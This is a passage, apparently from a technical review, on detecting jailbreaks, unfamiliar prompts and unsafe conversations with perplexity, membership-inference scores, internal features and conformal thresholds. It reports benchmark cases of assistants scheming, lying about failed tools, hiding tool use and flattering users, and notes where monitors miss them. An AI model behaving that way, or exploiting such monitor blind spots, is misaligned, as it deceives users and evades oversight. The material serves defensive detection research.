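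Qiu, Huang and Lee (2019), in *A Neurally-Inspired Hierarchical Prediction Network for Spatiotemporal Sequence Learning and Prediction*, trained a network to predict video frames and then repeated two experiments from monkey research. Its units responded less to 25 familiar images than to 25 new ones. They also responded less to the second image of a pair when the pair came in the order the network had learned, although both images were familiar in either order. The weaker response appeared in units that represent features as well as in the error units. In this network, lower overall activity therefore indicates familiarity but doesn't directly measure prediction error.

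### Surprise-gated memory

A system that learns from experience can use surprise to decide what to store. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built two small systems that do this. The first classifies images. A fixed encoder turns each image into a vector, and a small predictor estimates the whole vector from a partly hidden view of the image. The predictor's error is the measure of surprise, and the system stores an image only if this error is high. On new images, the error separated images of classes used to train the predictor from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.0. Storing only surprising examples roughly halved the memory without a measurable loss of accuracy, although each result comes from a single run.

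The second system uses a novelty score to control how a vision-language model answers. If the score is below 0.35, the system instructs the model to answer with confidence. Between 0.35 and 0.65 the model hedges, and above 0.65 it says the thing is new to it and asks the user to explain. In a test with people, places, technical items and invented terms, the detector separated concepts the system had been taught from ones it had not with an AUROC of 0.966.

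The second system's score is one minus a calibrated similarity between the input and its best match in memory. That makes it a nearest-neighbour familiarity score rather than a measure of prediction error, although Mouchon presents both systems as using one prediction-error signal. The calibration matters because unrelated items had a raw similarity of about 0.72 in one of the encoders. Before calibration, a new image therefore scored only 0.39, and the model made things up about it. After calibration, new items scored about 1.0 and known ones about 0.14.

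The test was also small, with 15 known and 15 novel concepts in each of eight draws, and it included no harmful prompts. "Known" meant that someone had explicitly taught the system the concept, so the detector had to check whether a matching entry existed. This is a much clearer question than whether a new message resembles a bank's varied traffic.

Mouchon and Lainault (2026) later applied a similar score to noisier data. In *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization*, they used it to decide whether a voice in a meeting belonged to someone who had already spoken. The AUROC fell to 0.866, which they attribute to noise in short recordings from a distant microphone. Their system mistook a known speaker for a new one in only about one in a thousand decisions, but almost any score could achieve that rate with a strict enough threshold. They tested accuracy on three meetings and five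 broadcast recordings.

### Uncertainty about the answer

A detector can also use the model's confidence in its own output. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but in the same test of known and novel concepts, this stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.618. The probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether it knew the concept did worse than chance, at 0.292, because it answered "yes" as readily for invented concepts as for real ones.

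Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, use the surprisal of the tokens the model writes instead of the prompt's. They consider perplexity filters on the prompt ineffective against well-written attacks, and expect a successful jailbreak to be detectable in the answer. A safety-trained model is confident both when it refuses harmful requests and when it answers ordinary questions. A jailbreak makes it give an answer with little precedent in its training, so it should be less certain about the first few words.

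Their detector lets the model generate ten tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and scores them whether or not the model refuses. A separate search for standard refusal phrases tells the researchers which attacks failed. The score, TokenSAR, comes from another group, which had designed it to detect made-up answers. TokenSAR gives more weight to tokens that carry meaning. It removes each token in turn and measures how similar the sentence is to the original. The relevance of the token is 1 minus that similarity, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The score is

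TokenSAR = Σ_i (weight of token i) × (−log p(token i))

Suppose an answer has three tokens with surprisals of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.3 nats, and relevances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is 1.28, compared with 0.8 for a plain average.

The main experiment used 50 ordinary prompts, 50 plainly worded harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. The table gives the average TokenSAR of the middle half of each group, and the share of the plain harmful requests that the model answered:

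| Model | Ordinary | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Plain harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% |

Jailbreaks scored clearly higher than ordinary prompts on every model here except Vicuna, where they scored lower. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since the method depends on a conflict that such training creates. On a seventh model, Falcon3 7B, none of the jailbreaks worked, so there was little to detect.

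The plain harmful requests are more troubling because their scores are close to those of ordinary prompts, even on Mistral and the DeepSeek model, which answered most of them. The researchers warn that their keyword search for refusals is unreliable on Mistral and Vicuna. A model that answers a harmful request can apparently begin as confidently as it would for a harmless one, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

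The usual measure of detection here is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On Llama 3 8B, TokenSAR scored 0.84, compared with 0.69 for a version without the relevance weights and 0.63 for Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model. The weights made no difference on Llama 2. Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because it classifies text by its content and was given only ten tokens of each answer. It still scored much higher than TokenSAR on Vicuna, at 0.88 compared with 0.45.

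A larger test with 200 prompts of each type gave broadly similar results, but it used the same methods for disguising the requests, so the scores may partly reflect how a model responds to one format. On the DeepSeek model, the jailbreak scores were 0.81 at both the lower and upper quartiles, which suggests that most of its answers opened with the same ten tokens.

The threshold would also need to change before anyone could use the detector on a public service. Rubenbauer and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of scores for ordinary prompts. This lets them choose a threshold without examples of attacks, but the detector then flags about a quarter of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, there would be about 2,500 false alarms for every attack. The researchers also assume that attackers don't adapt, and concede that someone who knew about the detector could look for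 prompts that make the model answer confidently.

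## Telling text seen in training from text not seen

A low perplexity can mean that a model was trained on a text, or only that the text is easy to predict. Privacy and copyright researchers need to tell these cases apart, a task they call membership inference. Given a text and a model, they try to decide whether the text was in the model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. If membership inference worked well, an operator could find out which texts a model was pretrained on without having a copy of the pretraining data.

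### Scores from prediction error

The simplest score is the loss, which is the mean surprisal per token, or equivalently the logarithm of the perplexity. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so the method classifies a text as seen in training if its loss is below some cutoff. But a nursery rhyme can have a low loss whether or not that particular copy was in the training data.

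A second score subtracts the loss under another model, the reference model. Suppose the rhyme has a loss of 0.5 nats under both models, while the minutes of a council meeting have a loss of 2.4 under the target model and 3.0 under the reference model. The differences are 0 and −0.6, so by this score the minutes are more likely to have been in the training data, despite their much higher loss. The background-model correction for perplexity uses the same subtraction, but here the reference model should have trained on similar texts but not on this one, which is hard to arrange. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly, partly because separately collected sets of web text overlap. Another correction, the zlib score, takes less compute and divides the loss by the text's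 compressed size.

Min-K%, from 2023, looks only at the worst-predicted tokens. If S is the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

(1/|S|) Σ_{t in S} −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from training has fewer of them. Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In the first, every token has a surprisal of 2 nats. In the second, eight tokens have a surprisal of 1 nat and two have 6. Both texts have a loss of 2, but with k = 20 their scores are 2 and 6, so the first looks more like a text from training.

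Min-K%++ also allows for what else the model might have predicted at each position. It replaces the log-probability of each token with

(log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − μ_t) / σ_t

and averages the lowest k percent of the results. Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.1 scores −3 if the model gave the other 0.9 to a single rival. It scores +3 if the model spread the other 0.9 evenly over 90 rivals, because it was then the model's favourite by a wide margin.

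### Near chance in a fair test

Duan and colleagues tested these scores, except Min-K%++, on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, so both came from the same sources. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates members from non-members, which take the place of ID and OOD inputs. Over the whole Pile, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.51 for a model with 160 million parameters. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the loss had an AUROC of 0.513, Min-K% 0.521 and the reference score 0.558.

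Code from GitHub was the only exception, with AUROCs of up to about 0.7, and even those scores may have little to do with memory of individual files. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) includes a "blind" baseline, a classifier that judges text without using the model. On a somewhat different sample of GitHub code, this baseline reached 0.79, while the loss and Min-K% both reached 0.81 on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Min-K%++ also reached 0.79 on the code, but only 0.52 to 0.56 on web pages, academic papers and forum discussions.

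### A stronger attack

The scores may have been too crude. The strongest attacks train many reference models, which takes so much compute that nobody had tried it at this scale until Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

Their method, LiRA, trains each reference model on a random half of a large pool of texts, so each text is in the training data of about half the models. For a given text, LiRA calculates whether the target model's loss fits better with the losses of the models that trained on the text or with those of the models that didn't. Suppose the losses average 2.50 for models that trained on the text and 2.55 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed, a target loss of 2.48 is about 2.5 times as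 probable under the first group as under the second.

Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack and trained every model for one pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter. The results were better than chance but still weak:

| Parameters (millions) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

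The researchers had expected size to make little difference, and they offer only tentative reasons for the uneven pattern. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUROC by only 0.2 percent, so adding more wouldn't help much. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not in it.

An operator couldn't run this attack on a commercial model, so the result is useful mainly as an upper bound. If an attack using 128 purpose-built reference models can't reliably detect whether a text was in the training data, a single perplexity score is unlikely to do so.

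### Why one text leaves so little trace

The 140-million-parameter model trained on about 7 million texts, so it had 20 parameters per text. A typical text was 400 tokens long, so the model can't have stored more than a small fraction of the texts word for word. From each text it mostly learns what that text shares with many others, which also lowers the loss on unseen texts of the same kind.

In a single pass through the training data, each text also contributes to only one update of the parameters, and later updates can gradually erase its effect. Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts and texts seen later in training were easier to identify. Repetition makes texts much easier to identify. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744. Ten passes over the full data raised the 140-million-parameter model's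 AUROC from 0.573 to 0.797. Duan and colleagues likewise found that their attacks worked better on models that had made more passes.

The other difficulty is that the line between seen and unseen text is blurry, because a non-member is often a new arrangement of phrases that the model has seen. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive words) in each non-member also appear somewhere in the Pile's training portion. The average was over 30 percent for Wikipedia articles and 77 percent for GitHub code.

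A loss score can also fail to recognize text that is almost identical to training text. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in real members with a random one. A loss threshold that wrongly accepted 10 percent of ordinary non-members accepted none of these altered copies. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) similarly notes that a paraphrased member may keep all its sensitive information but no longer match the training text. Such a score would be close to useless in a prompt detector, which needs to recognize a known attack even when one word has changed.

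### Splitting by date

Earlier work had reported much better results, with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.8. The non-members in those tests tended to be newer than the model. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. The model therefore can't have trained on the non-members, but they also mention people, products and events that no member mentions.

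Duan and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the same model (12 billion parameters) and changing only the non-members. These are the AUROCs for Wikipedia:

| Score | Same period as members | Few 7-grams in the training data | Created from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |

The last two columns are alike because newer articles share fewer phrases with the training data, with an average 7-gram overlap of 13.9 percent. A threshold fitted to such a test detects newer text, which in the test happens to be the text not seen in training.

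The last two columns are an artefact for someone studying privacy, but they are more encouraging than the first for someone building a detector of unfamiliar prompts. They show that the model's prediction error changes when a text's wording differs from that of the training data.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) present the newest benchmark, which is designed to remove these differences altogether. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary, and by date and quality where they could, then checked that a classifier given only the words did no better than chance at telling them apart. Across models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, the best of 15 methods that need no labelled examples was the old zlib score, with an average AUROC of 0.68. Min-K% got 0.66, plain perplexity 0.65 and Min-K%++ 0.56. Methods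 trained on labelled members and non-members also peaked at 0.68, and did worse on kinds of text they hadn't been trained on.

These averages are higher than Duan and colleagues' mostly because collections of maths problems were far easier to detect than anything else. On pretraining text alone, zlib averaged 0.59 and Min-K% 0.57. Those figures may still be slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues excluded non-members that share many 13-grams with the training data, and a filter of that type raised the scores in Duan and colleagues' test. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, some AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42, far more than the gap between any method and chance.

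### Features for known and unknown names

A model may retain no trace of a particular article about a basketball player and still have learned who the player is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this inside Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large dictionary:

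x ≈ Σ_j a_j d_j + b

Each d_j is a direction, a_j is its strength for this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the number of nonzero strengths, so each token activates only a few directions. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can name.

The search went as follows:

1. Ask the model for facts about players, films, cities and songs. Call a name "known" if it gets at least two facts right and "unknown" if it gets them all wrong, and discard the rest.
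2. Record which features are active at the last token of each name.
3. For each feature, subtract the share of unknown names that activate it from the share of known names that do, or the reverse for an "unknown" feature.
4. Keep the feature whose worst result across the four types is best, ignoring any that are active on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

The last step favours features that work for every type of name, and the best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown features were active more often on these, and the known features less often.

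To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the representation at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Editing the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known feature reduced them slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it would otherwise have declined. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

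Attention seems to be part of the mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in the later layers extract information about a name from its last token, and give that token more weight when the name is known. Strengthening the feature that marks names as unknown lowered this weight even for well-known names, which would make that information harder to retrieve.

This looks like better evidence of familiarity than perplexity, since the signal is specific to a name and the model evidently uses it. But the labels come from the model's answers, not its training data. A player mentioned twice in the training text may well be labeled unknown because the model can't recall anything about him. The features are therefore evidence of what a model can recall, which is related to what it saw in training but not the same.

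### When a familiar name misleads

A 2025 Anthropic study traced the internal steps behind answers from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described a similar arrangement. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie, Here's What Really Happens Inside ChatGPT* reproduces the study's example, in which the name Michael Jordan turns off the default but the invented name Michael Batkin does not.

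The weakness is that the suppression depends on the name rather than the particular fact requested. If a user asks for the title of a minor paper by a famous scientist, the scientist's name can be familiar enough to turn off the default refusal even if the model can't recall the title. The model then makes up a title.

Small changes to a name can cause the opposite error. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown feature was active on "Michael Joordan", though most readers would recognise the player despite the misspelling. An alarm based on that feature would flag many ordinary typos.

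Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for features that predict wrong answers among the questions a model attempted. The best one in an earlier small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.732, so even a feature chosen to predict errors misses many of them. This feature tended to be active on text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation.

### Checking perplexity against a corpus

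Most studies that use perplexity to measure familiarity can't check that measure, because the training text is private. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked it using OLMo 7B and its public training corpus, Dolma. They made altered versions of a set of simple true and false statements, using typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order or translation. For each statement, they counted how often each of its 6-grams appears in Dolma, averaged the counts and took the logarithm.

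Across 12 versions of the set, this count and the average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69, so versions with more common wording tended to have lower perplexity. This supports using perplexity as a rough measure of a model's exposure to a kind of wording. The support is weaker for single prompts, because each of the 12 points averages over a whole set of statements.

Because the count is averaged over a statement's 6-grams, one very common phrase can make a largely new statement look more familiar than a statement made up entirely of known phrases. For example, if one 6-gram appears a million times and the other nine never appear, the average is 100,000 and its natural logarithm is 11.5. If all ten appear 1,000 times, the logarithm is only 6.9.

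Haller and colleagues mainly studied what happens to a model's knowledge as wording becomes less familiar. Earlier work had shown that a small classifier, called a probe, can often tell true statements from false ones using a model's representations. On the original statements, two such probes on Llama 3.1 8B and a method that asks the model directly all had AUROCs of at least 0.96. All three got steadily worse as changes to the wording raised perplexity, though a person would still understand the altered statements. The researchers retrained the probes on each altered set, so the decline shows that the representations of true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that the old probes failed to transfer.

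The pattern has exceptions. Gemma 3 4B was barely affected. Translation into French or Spanish hardly raised perplexity, but it did more damage than that small rise would predict. Truth probes also weren't always more robust on topics that had lower perplexity to begin with. So high perplexity is a reasonable warning that a truth probe may be less accurate, but a probe can also be inaccurate when perplexity is low.

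### One text or a kind of text

Averaging a weak score over many texts can make it a strong signal about the whole collection. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.55 for single texts, about what Duan and colleagues found, and is roughly normally distributed. Averaging it over 100 independent texts, either all seen in training or all unseen, raises the AUROC to about 0.90. Averaging also magnifies any difference in date or style between the collections, so an auditor still needs closely matched texts for comparison.

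A prompt detector usually has to judge one prompt at a time, so it can't average in this way. The prompt's perplexity can help show that it is in an unusual language, uses unusual wording or mentions things newer than the model. If the operator can read the model's internal features, those features can add evidence about whether the model recognises a name. Neither signal can reliably show whether that exact prompt was in the training data.

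The same limit applies to safety training. An operator might want to know whether a model was trained to refuse a particular jailbreak, because the model should then be more likely to refuse it. On OLMo 2's post-training data, which includes conversations and examples of preferred answers, the zlib score averaged 0.67, which means it puts about a third of random pairs of a member and a non-member in the wrong order. The operator would learn more by sending the jailbreak to the model and reading the reply.

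## Setting the threshold and combining scores

An operator who has only normal prompts can turn a score into a working detector in four steps:

1. Fit the detector to some of the normal prompts and hold out the rest.
2. Decide what share of normal prompts the system can afford to flag, for example 1 percent.
3. Score the held-out prompts and set the threshold so that it flags that share of them.
4. Decide what happens to a flagged prompt.

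The held-out prompts must be separate from the detector's reference examples because those examples get scores that are too low. Under a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, every reference example is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold set on those distances would flag practically every new prompt.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal anomaly detection turns the third step into a formula. With n held-out normal prompts, the conformal p-value of a new prompt x is

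p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most α, the tolerated false-alarm rate. Suppose the bank holds out 1,000 messages and sets α to 1 percent. If six of them score at least as high as a new message, the new message's p-value is 7/1,001, or 0.7 percent, and the detector flags it. If 30 do, the p-value is 3.1 percent and the message passes.

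A new message from the same source as the held-out ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1 percent. This limit holds however the score is computed. Even random scores would meet it, but they would catch only about 1 percent of attacks.

The smallest p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 held-out prompts, a detector with α at 1 percent can never flag anything. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score among them, which could be low by chance. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that α limits the share of normal prompts flagged only on average over the held-out sets an operator might draw. With 99 held-out prompts, about 14 percent of operators would flag more than 2 percent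 of normal prompts. Bates and colleagues derive a stricter p-value that keeps the share flagged within the limit for a chosen proportion of held-out sets, though this sometimes means catching fewer outliers.

A larger held-out set also makes the false-alarm rate vary less. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) drew held-out sets of different sizes for an email classifier, with α set to 1 percent. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.6 percent at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails.

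Since all the p-values depend on one held-out set, they tend to be too low or too high together. This can cause extra false alarms when an operator pools a day's p-values with Fisher's test, a standard way of combining them, to check whether traffic as a whole has drifted. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with large samples and three new prompts for every held-out one, a Fisher's test set to a 5 percent error rate wrongly reports drift 20.5 percent of the time. Adjusting the test's cutoff corrects the error rate.

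### What a flag triggers

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm does. It is lower when an alarm refuses a customer's request than when it triggers a second automated check, because an unnecessary check does almost no harm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that frequent false alarms can also cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system.

Bista and colleagues assign different actions to different p-values. The last column shows how many of 10,000 legitimate emails would land in each tier on average, assuming no tied scores:

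| p-value | Action | Legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Clear automatically | 9,000 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | Analyst reviews | 900 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | Specialist reviews | 50 |
| 0.005 or less | Block automatically, but reversibly | 50 |

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes a similar division of labour between classifiers trained to recognise harm. The first classifier uses little compute and screens every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. In one version it passed on about 10 percent of traffic, which would be far too high for a refusal rate. The final system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. An OOD detector seems best suited to the first classifier's role, because a person or another system still has to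 check whether an unfamiliar prompt is harmful. The bank could also use a fallback, such as a standard reply or a transfer to a human agent.

A score needs enough distinct values to place a threshold precisely. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it gave only 11 different answers. A threshold tuned to allow a 1 percent false alarm rate on one set of emails produced a 4 percent rate on another. The conformal threshold reduced the rate to 0.8 percent, but the share of unwanted emails caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 percent. GPT-4o gave ten different answers, and the share caught fell from 88.7 to 56.4 percent because the next available cutoff was much stricter.

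### An example with dropout tolerance

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) apply conformal detection to language models specialised in medicine. Their score measures how many neurons they can switch off in one layer before the model's answer changes. They expect a specialised model to store knowledge of its own field redundantly, so its answers in that field should withstand the loss of more neurons.

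For each prompt, the detector works as follows:

1. Get the model's normal answer, and list the 30 neurons in one layer that are most active at its last token.
2. Switch off more and more of these neurons, and ask GPT-4o each time whether the new answer still means the same.
3. Note the fraction of the layer's neurons that it took to change the answer. The anomaly score is 1 minus that fraction.
4. Turn the score into a p-value using held-out prompts.
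5. Do the same for two other layers, then average the three p-values and double the result.

Doubling the average of the three p-values keeps the false-alarm limit valid however strongly they depend on one another. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 average 0.03, which doubles to 0.06. With α at 5 percent, the prompt passes, although two of the three layers would have flagged it on their own.

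For an eye-care model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions about COVID-19 and 0.91 on general medical exam questions. For a mental-health model, the figures were 0.95 and 0.96. Part of the improvement over simpler versions is hard to explain. For one layer of the eye-care model, the AUROC on the COVID-19 questions rose from 0.53 to 0.77 when scores were converted to p-values. This conversion keeps prompts in nearly the same order, so it should hardly change the AUROC. Something else in the comparison probably accounts for the rise, perhaps the treatment of answers that never changed.

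The score also responds to the format of a question. Multiple-choice questions made up 41 percent of the questions whose answers changed most easily, but only 10 percent of those whose answers took the most neurons to change. The medical exam set consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, so the detector may have been responding partly to the format.

The false-alarm rate stayed below the limit at every setting for the eye-care model, but exceeded it at the higher settings for the mental-health model. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to held-out data that did not represent the training distribution well enough. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each prompt requires generating many additional answers and judging each one.

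### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee limits how often the detector flags normal prompts, but not how many harmful ones it misses. It also applies only to the overall rate. If 1 percent of the bank's normal prompts are in Welsh, a detector could flag all of them and no other normal prompts, and still meet a 1 percent limit.

Even the overall false-alarm rate can exceed the limit α when normal traffic changes. If ε is the total variation distance between the old and new traffic distributions (the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two), the rate can rise to α + ε. When Bista and colleagues set a threshold to flag 1 percent of legitimate Enron emails and applied it to legitimate emails from another public collection, one classifier flagged 2.1 percent.

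The change from curated prompts to real ones can be much larger. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. One, MTK, compares a prompt's representations with stored benign and malicious examples. With a 5 percent threshold set on 200 curated instructions, it flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts controlled false alarms better across the detectors tested, but detection rates were then low for some jailbreak families despite a high AUROC.

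An operator should therefore use recent traffic for the held-out set, but the choice of traffic can introduce its own bias. Suppose the bank renews the set every month from messages that the detector let through. The highest-scoring 1 percent is always missing, so each new threshold is lower than the last. By the tenth threshold, the detector would flag nearly 10 percent of normal messages. The bank needs a random sample of all its traffic, with people checking the flagged messages in that sample. It also needs to set the threshold again after any change to the model or the score.

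### Adding an OOD score to a guard model

An operator who already has a guard model can add an OOD detector and flag any prompt that either one flags. The false-alarm rates can then add up, so each should be limited to about 0.5 percent to keep the overall rate within 1 percent. Alternatively, the operator can sum the two scores and set one threshold on the total.

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built around their restricted training set, tests the second approach. They describe the idea as flagging whatever fails either check, but what they compute is a weighted sum:

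S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ compensates for the scores' different scales. Typical Mahalanobis distances range from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores are much smaller. With λ = 0.1, a conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 60 has a total of 7. A conversation with a safer guard score of −2 but a distance of 95 has a total of 7.5, so it counts as more suspicious.

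Feng and colleagues choose λ without using any of the seven held-out failures. They take the largest value that does not reduce the share of in-distribution unsafe conversations caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. They set the threshold using 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations, about 22 of which score above it. This gives the OOD score as much influence as possible without making a guard model trained on narrow data worse at catching familiar kinds of harm.

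Four of the held-out failures have unusual prompts: jailbreaks, coding requests that the assistant answers with insecure code, and two kinds of deception about tools (external software the assistant can call). The other three have ordinary prompts but unusual answers. In "scheming" conversations, the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a harmful aim that it plans to hide. In "controlling" conversations, it subtly steers users towards actions that harm them. In "extreme sycophancy" conversations, it flatters users lavishly.

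The table gives the percentage of each kind that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
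| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all rows | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

Feng and colleagues include the in-distribution row in their reported averages. For the seven held-out failures alone, the average rises from 31.3 to 39.2 percent, a slightly larger gain from a lower base. Detection improves most for jailbreaks, but all the monitors miss nearly all of the insecure code and deception about tools.

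Two alternatives did worse. Taking the highest score from five guard models caught 37.1 percent on average, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Prompting an instruction-following model to rate each conversation caught 18.2 percent, and the same method caught nothing with five of the six base models tested. That could happen if more than 1 percent of safe conversations got the worst possible rating, which would leave no usable threshold.

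### When each score helps

Perplexity works best when many tokens are surprising. Sycophantic answers contain flattery throughout, so their average surprisal is high. When an assistant falsely reports that a tool worked, only a few tokens are unusual, so averaging over the whole response hides them.

To see where Mahalanobis distance helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the representations from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model in two dimensions. In-distribution conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell near the same line, and the distance score added relatively little for them. Insecure code and deception about tools lay far from it and had the largest relative gains, but those gains were small in absolute terms. Detection of insecure code rose from 0 to 3.2 percent, while detection of jailbreaks rose from 32.0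 to 54.2 percent.

The choice of vector mattered about as much as the choice of score. With Gemma 2 9B, Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's last token raised the average to 44.8 percent. Using the mean of the guard's token vectors instead gave only 39.3 percent, and using the last token of the original model, before guard training, gave 39.4 percent. Guard training uses the last token to separate safe from unsafe conversations, so the best OOD score contains some information about harm.

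The number of extra detections also depends on the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the average from 44.1 to 56.3 percent. At 0.5 percent, the average rose only from 33.7 to 34.9 percent. An operator who needs a very strict threshold can therefore expect little from the combination.

### Compared with a larger guard or more data

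Feng and colleagues say that a small guard model with OOD detection can beat a guard model 20 times larger. They base this on Qwen2.5, where the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both OOD scores averaged 36.7 percent and the 32-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 36.0 percent. The result doesn't hold for Gemma 2, where the 2-billion-parameter guard with both scores averaged 34.8 percent and the 27-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 40.4 percent. Adding OOD detection may still take less compute, since even two small models need less than one large one.

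Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would solve the problem. For each failure, they trained a guard model on the other six plus the original data. With Gemma 2 9B, this guard caught 81.6 percent of scheming and 40.7 percent of hidden tool use, far more than any OOD combination did. Part of the gain comes from similarities between the failures, such as the two kinds of deception about tools. On jailbreaks, the more broadly trained guard caught 61.2 percent, less than the 70.0 percent caught by the original guard with both OOD scores added. It still caught less than 2 percent of insecure code.

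### Harmless conversations in Swahili

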